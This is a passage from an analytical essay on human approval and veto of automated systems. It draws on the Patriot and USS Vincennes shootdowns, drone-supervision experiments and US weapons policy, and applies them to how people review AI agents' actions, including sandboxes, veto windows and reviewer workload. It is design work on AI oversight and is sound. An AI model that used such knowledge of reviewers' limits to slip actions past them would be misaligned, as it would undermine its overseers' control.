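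By 2017 the Army still hadn't lengthened the training much, and operators often moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Requiring consent returns the final decision to the operator, but an operator who has learned only to follow the software's recommendation will usually consent.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

A crew with several minutes and full control of the decision can still get it wrong. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* gives the death toll as 290.

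The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) counted seven minutes and five seconds between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain heard of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and had less than a minute left once the plane came within ten miles. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed.

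The mistake began in the first minutes, when a sailor identified the plane as an F-14 after receiving a military IFF code that never appeared again. The airliner was sending a civilian code. The military code may have come from another aircraft at the airport, because the sailor's equipment didn't automatically follow the airliner after take-off.

Another sailor checked the airline timetable but couldn't find the flight. *The Fog of War*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

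Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the data on his screen showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking his own screen. Two medical specialists who helped the investigators suggested that the petty officer was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected information that didn't fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The Aegis radar data were accurate throughout, but the captain's large displays couldn't show altitude, so he relied on what people told him.

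The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. If he was right, a glance at a screen might have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have determined whether the captain fired, because the plane had taken off from a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and hadn't answered any warnings. Both officers defended the captain, and they were reviewing the conduct of their own armed forces.

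The captain had more time than the Patriot crew but hardly any independent information, because most of what he heard came from people who had already accepted the F-14 label. An approver who reads only an agent's description of its own command is in a similar position. Extra time helps only if the approver uses it to check other evidence, such as the command itself or the files it would change.

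*Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents partly to the way the armed forces buy systems and develop software. According to Hawley, the Defense Department writes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most realistic testing until the design is nearly finished. By then, a display that confuses its operators is expensive to change, and the developers tend to treat the confusion as a training problem.

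### Experiments with consent and veto

Simulations can compare levels of automation without risking lives. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment in which 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, supervised four simulated armed drones. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with more changes of plan than the other. The participants were split into four groups of three, each with a different level of automation. Three groups armed and fired the weapons themselves, with varying help from the computer. For the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself but gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

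The group with the veto had the least waiting time. It also had the best results on several measures, but its drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Each group had only three people, so one careless person could have produced that difference. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the veto, because the other groups had to start each action instead of approving one that the computer proposed.

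In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had tested that missing arrangement. Their 12 participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones by controlling them manually, approving the computer's proposals, or letting the computer act unless they vetoed it. For half the participants, 5% of the computer's advice was wrong. Approving proposals had some clear performance advantages over manual control and the veto, but the effects on workload also depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't show that either mode is generally better. Together they suggest that a veto saves time when the computer is right but is dangerous when it is wrong.

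The waiting times in the 2005 experiment are more useful for designing approval steps. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan separated time spent dealing with a drone, time a drone spent in a queue, and time when a drone needed attention but the operator hadn't noticed. The last, which came from operators losing track of what was happening, made up 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Queues, which a second operator might have shortened, made up only 5% and 11%.

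The computer warned one group about busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. This group tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once, which overwhelmed them, and they performed worst of all. A dashboard that forecasts every agent's future requests could have the same effect on a reviewer.

A veto doesn't remove the limit on how many machines one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates that, even with a veto, time lost through poor awareness cuts the number of drones an operator can handle by 36%. A similar loss would reduce the example team's ratio from six agents per reviewer to about four.

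### Making the decision before the attack

When an attack leaves no time for judgement, people can use more of it beforehand. They can limit where a weapon may fire, when it is active and what it may fire at. A ship far from air routes can use broader settings than one near an airport. A crew can also switch to automatic mode when it expects a missile attack and switch back afterwards.

The Tornado inquiry points to several decisions that would have helped if made in advance. The Army could have programmed Patriot for the missiles Iraq had, loaded the missing IFF codes before the battery began work, or written firing rules that better protected friendly aircraft. Planners could have considered the batteries' locations when choosing return routes. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures are all in place before a target appears, so they don't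 delay the decision to fire. But a corridor protects a plane only if every battery crew knows about it, and an enemy who discovers it may use it too.

US policy also puts much of the human control before the moment of firing. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before first use. The directive exempts some defences from that review, including those that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks. An operator must supervise these defences, and they may target only objects such as missiles.

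This resembles the European trading rules, under which a person authorises an algorithm but not each order. In both cases, the approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Patriot's automatic mode suited the situation engineers first designed it for, but became dangerous when the Army used it in a different one.

Training is another way to act in advance. Hawley wants crews to practise difficult cases in which the system may be wrong, so they learn when to trust it. He warns that simulators may not be enough, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations that need skilled intervention. A crew that has practised with false missile tracks would still be better prepared for one than a crew that has seen only correct classifications.

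### Is a veto of a few seconds meaningful control?

A defender of the veto can argue that the operator's few seconds are only a small part of human control. Commanders have already chosen the place, the mode and the permitted targets, and can switch the system off. The targets are usually missiles, and the people under attack may die if the system waits for permission. The Vincennes case shows that a slower human decision isn't necessarily better. Hawley accepts that defending against an attack by many ballistic missiles requires a highly automated system, and warns that operators who interfere too much can make it fail.

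The opposing argument is that an operator who can't assess the target isn't controlling the shot. Under Sterz and colleagues' proposed test, a working abort button gives the operator power over the outcome, but a few seconds may be too little to learn anything the software doesn't already know. US law has long required "positive human control" over some missile defences. In Hawley's experience, nobody clearly defined the phrase, and officials often treated "a warm body" at the control station as enough. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

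The second argument is stronger for judging individual targets. In ten seconds, a person can sometimes spot a mistake if they know something the software doesn't, for example that a friendly plane is due to land, but they can't investigate why a plane isn't answering. A short veto can still be useful for stopping everything when the system is clearly misbehaving, or for delaying a shot while the radar collects more data, a delay that would probably have saved the Tornado. Armies should therefore not count the veto as a check on each target unless tests show that operators can use it that way.

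### Which lessons apply to AI agents?

Limits set in advance, such as a sandbox or a spending cap, transfer well to AI agents. A team should review them whenever it gives the agent a new kind of work, because a rule that was safe on a test database may be unsafe on a live one. Practice with failures also transfers, because reviewers who have seen an agent confidently propose a harmful command know better what to look for than those who have seen only routine requests.

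Missile defence has a much narrower task than overseeing an AI agent, however. Engineers know roughly how a ballistic missile flies, although other things are sometimes mistaken for one. Nobody has a similar description of the harmful actions of an agent that might be asked to do almost any office job.

Most agents also have no physical deadline. If the example team let each action go ahead unless someone vetoed it within 30 seconds, its ten agents would complete about 873 actions a day, 9% fewer than with no oversight. But a review takes a minute, so nobody could finish one in time. A two-minute window would allow a full review if the reviewer started promptly, but output would fall to about 686 actions if agents always waited for the whole window. With two reviewers and ordinary approval steps, the team completes 729, because each agent can continue as soon as someone answers.
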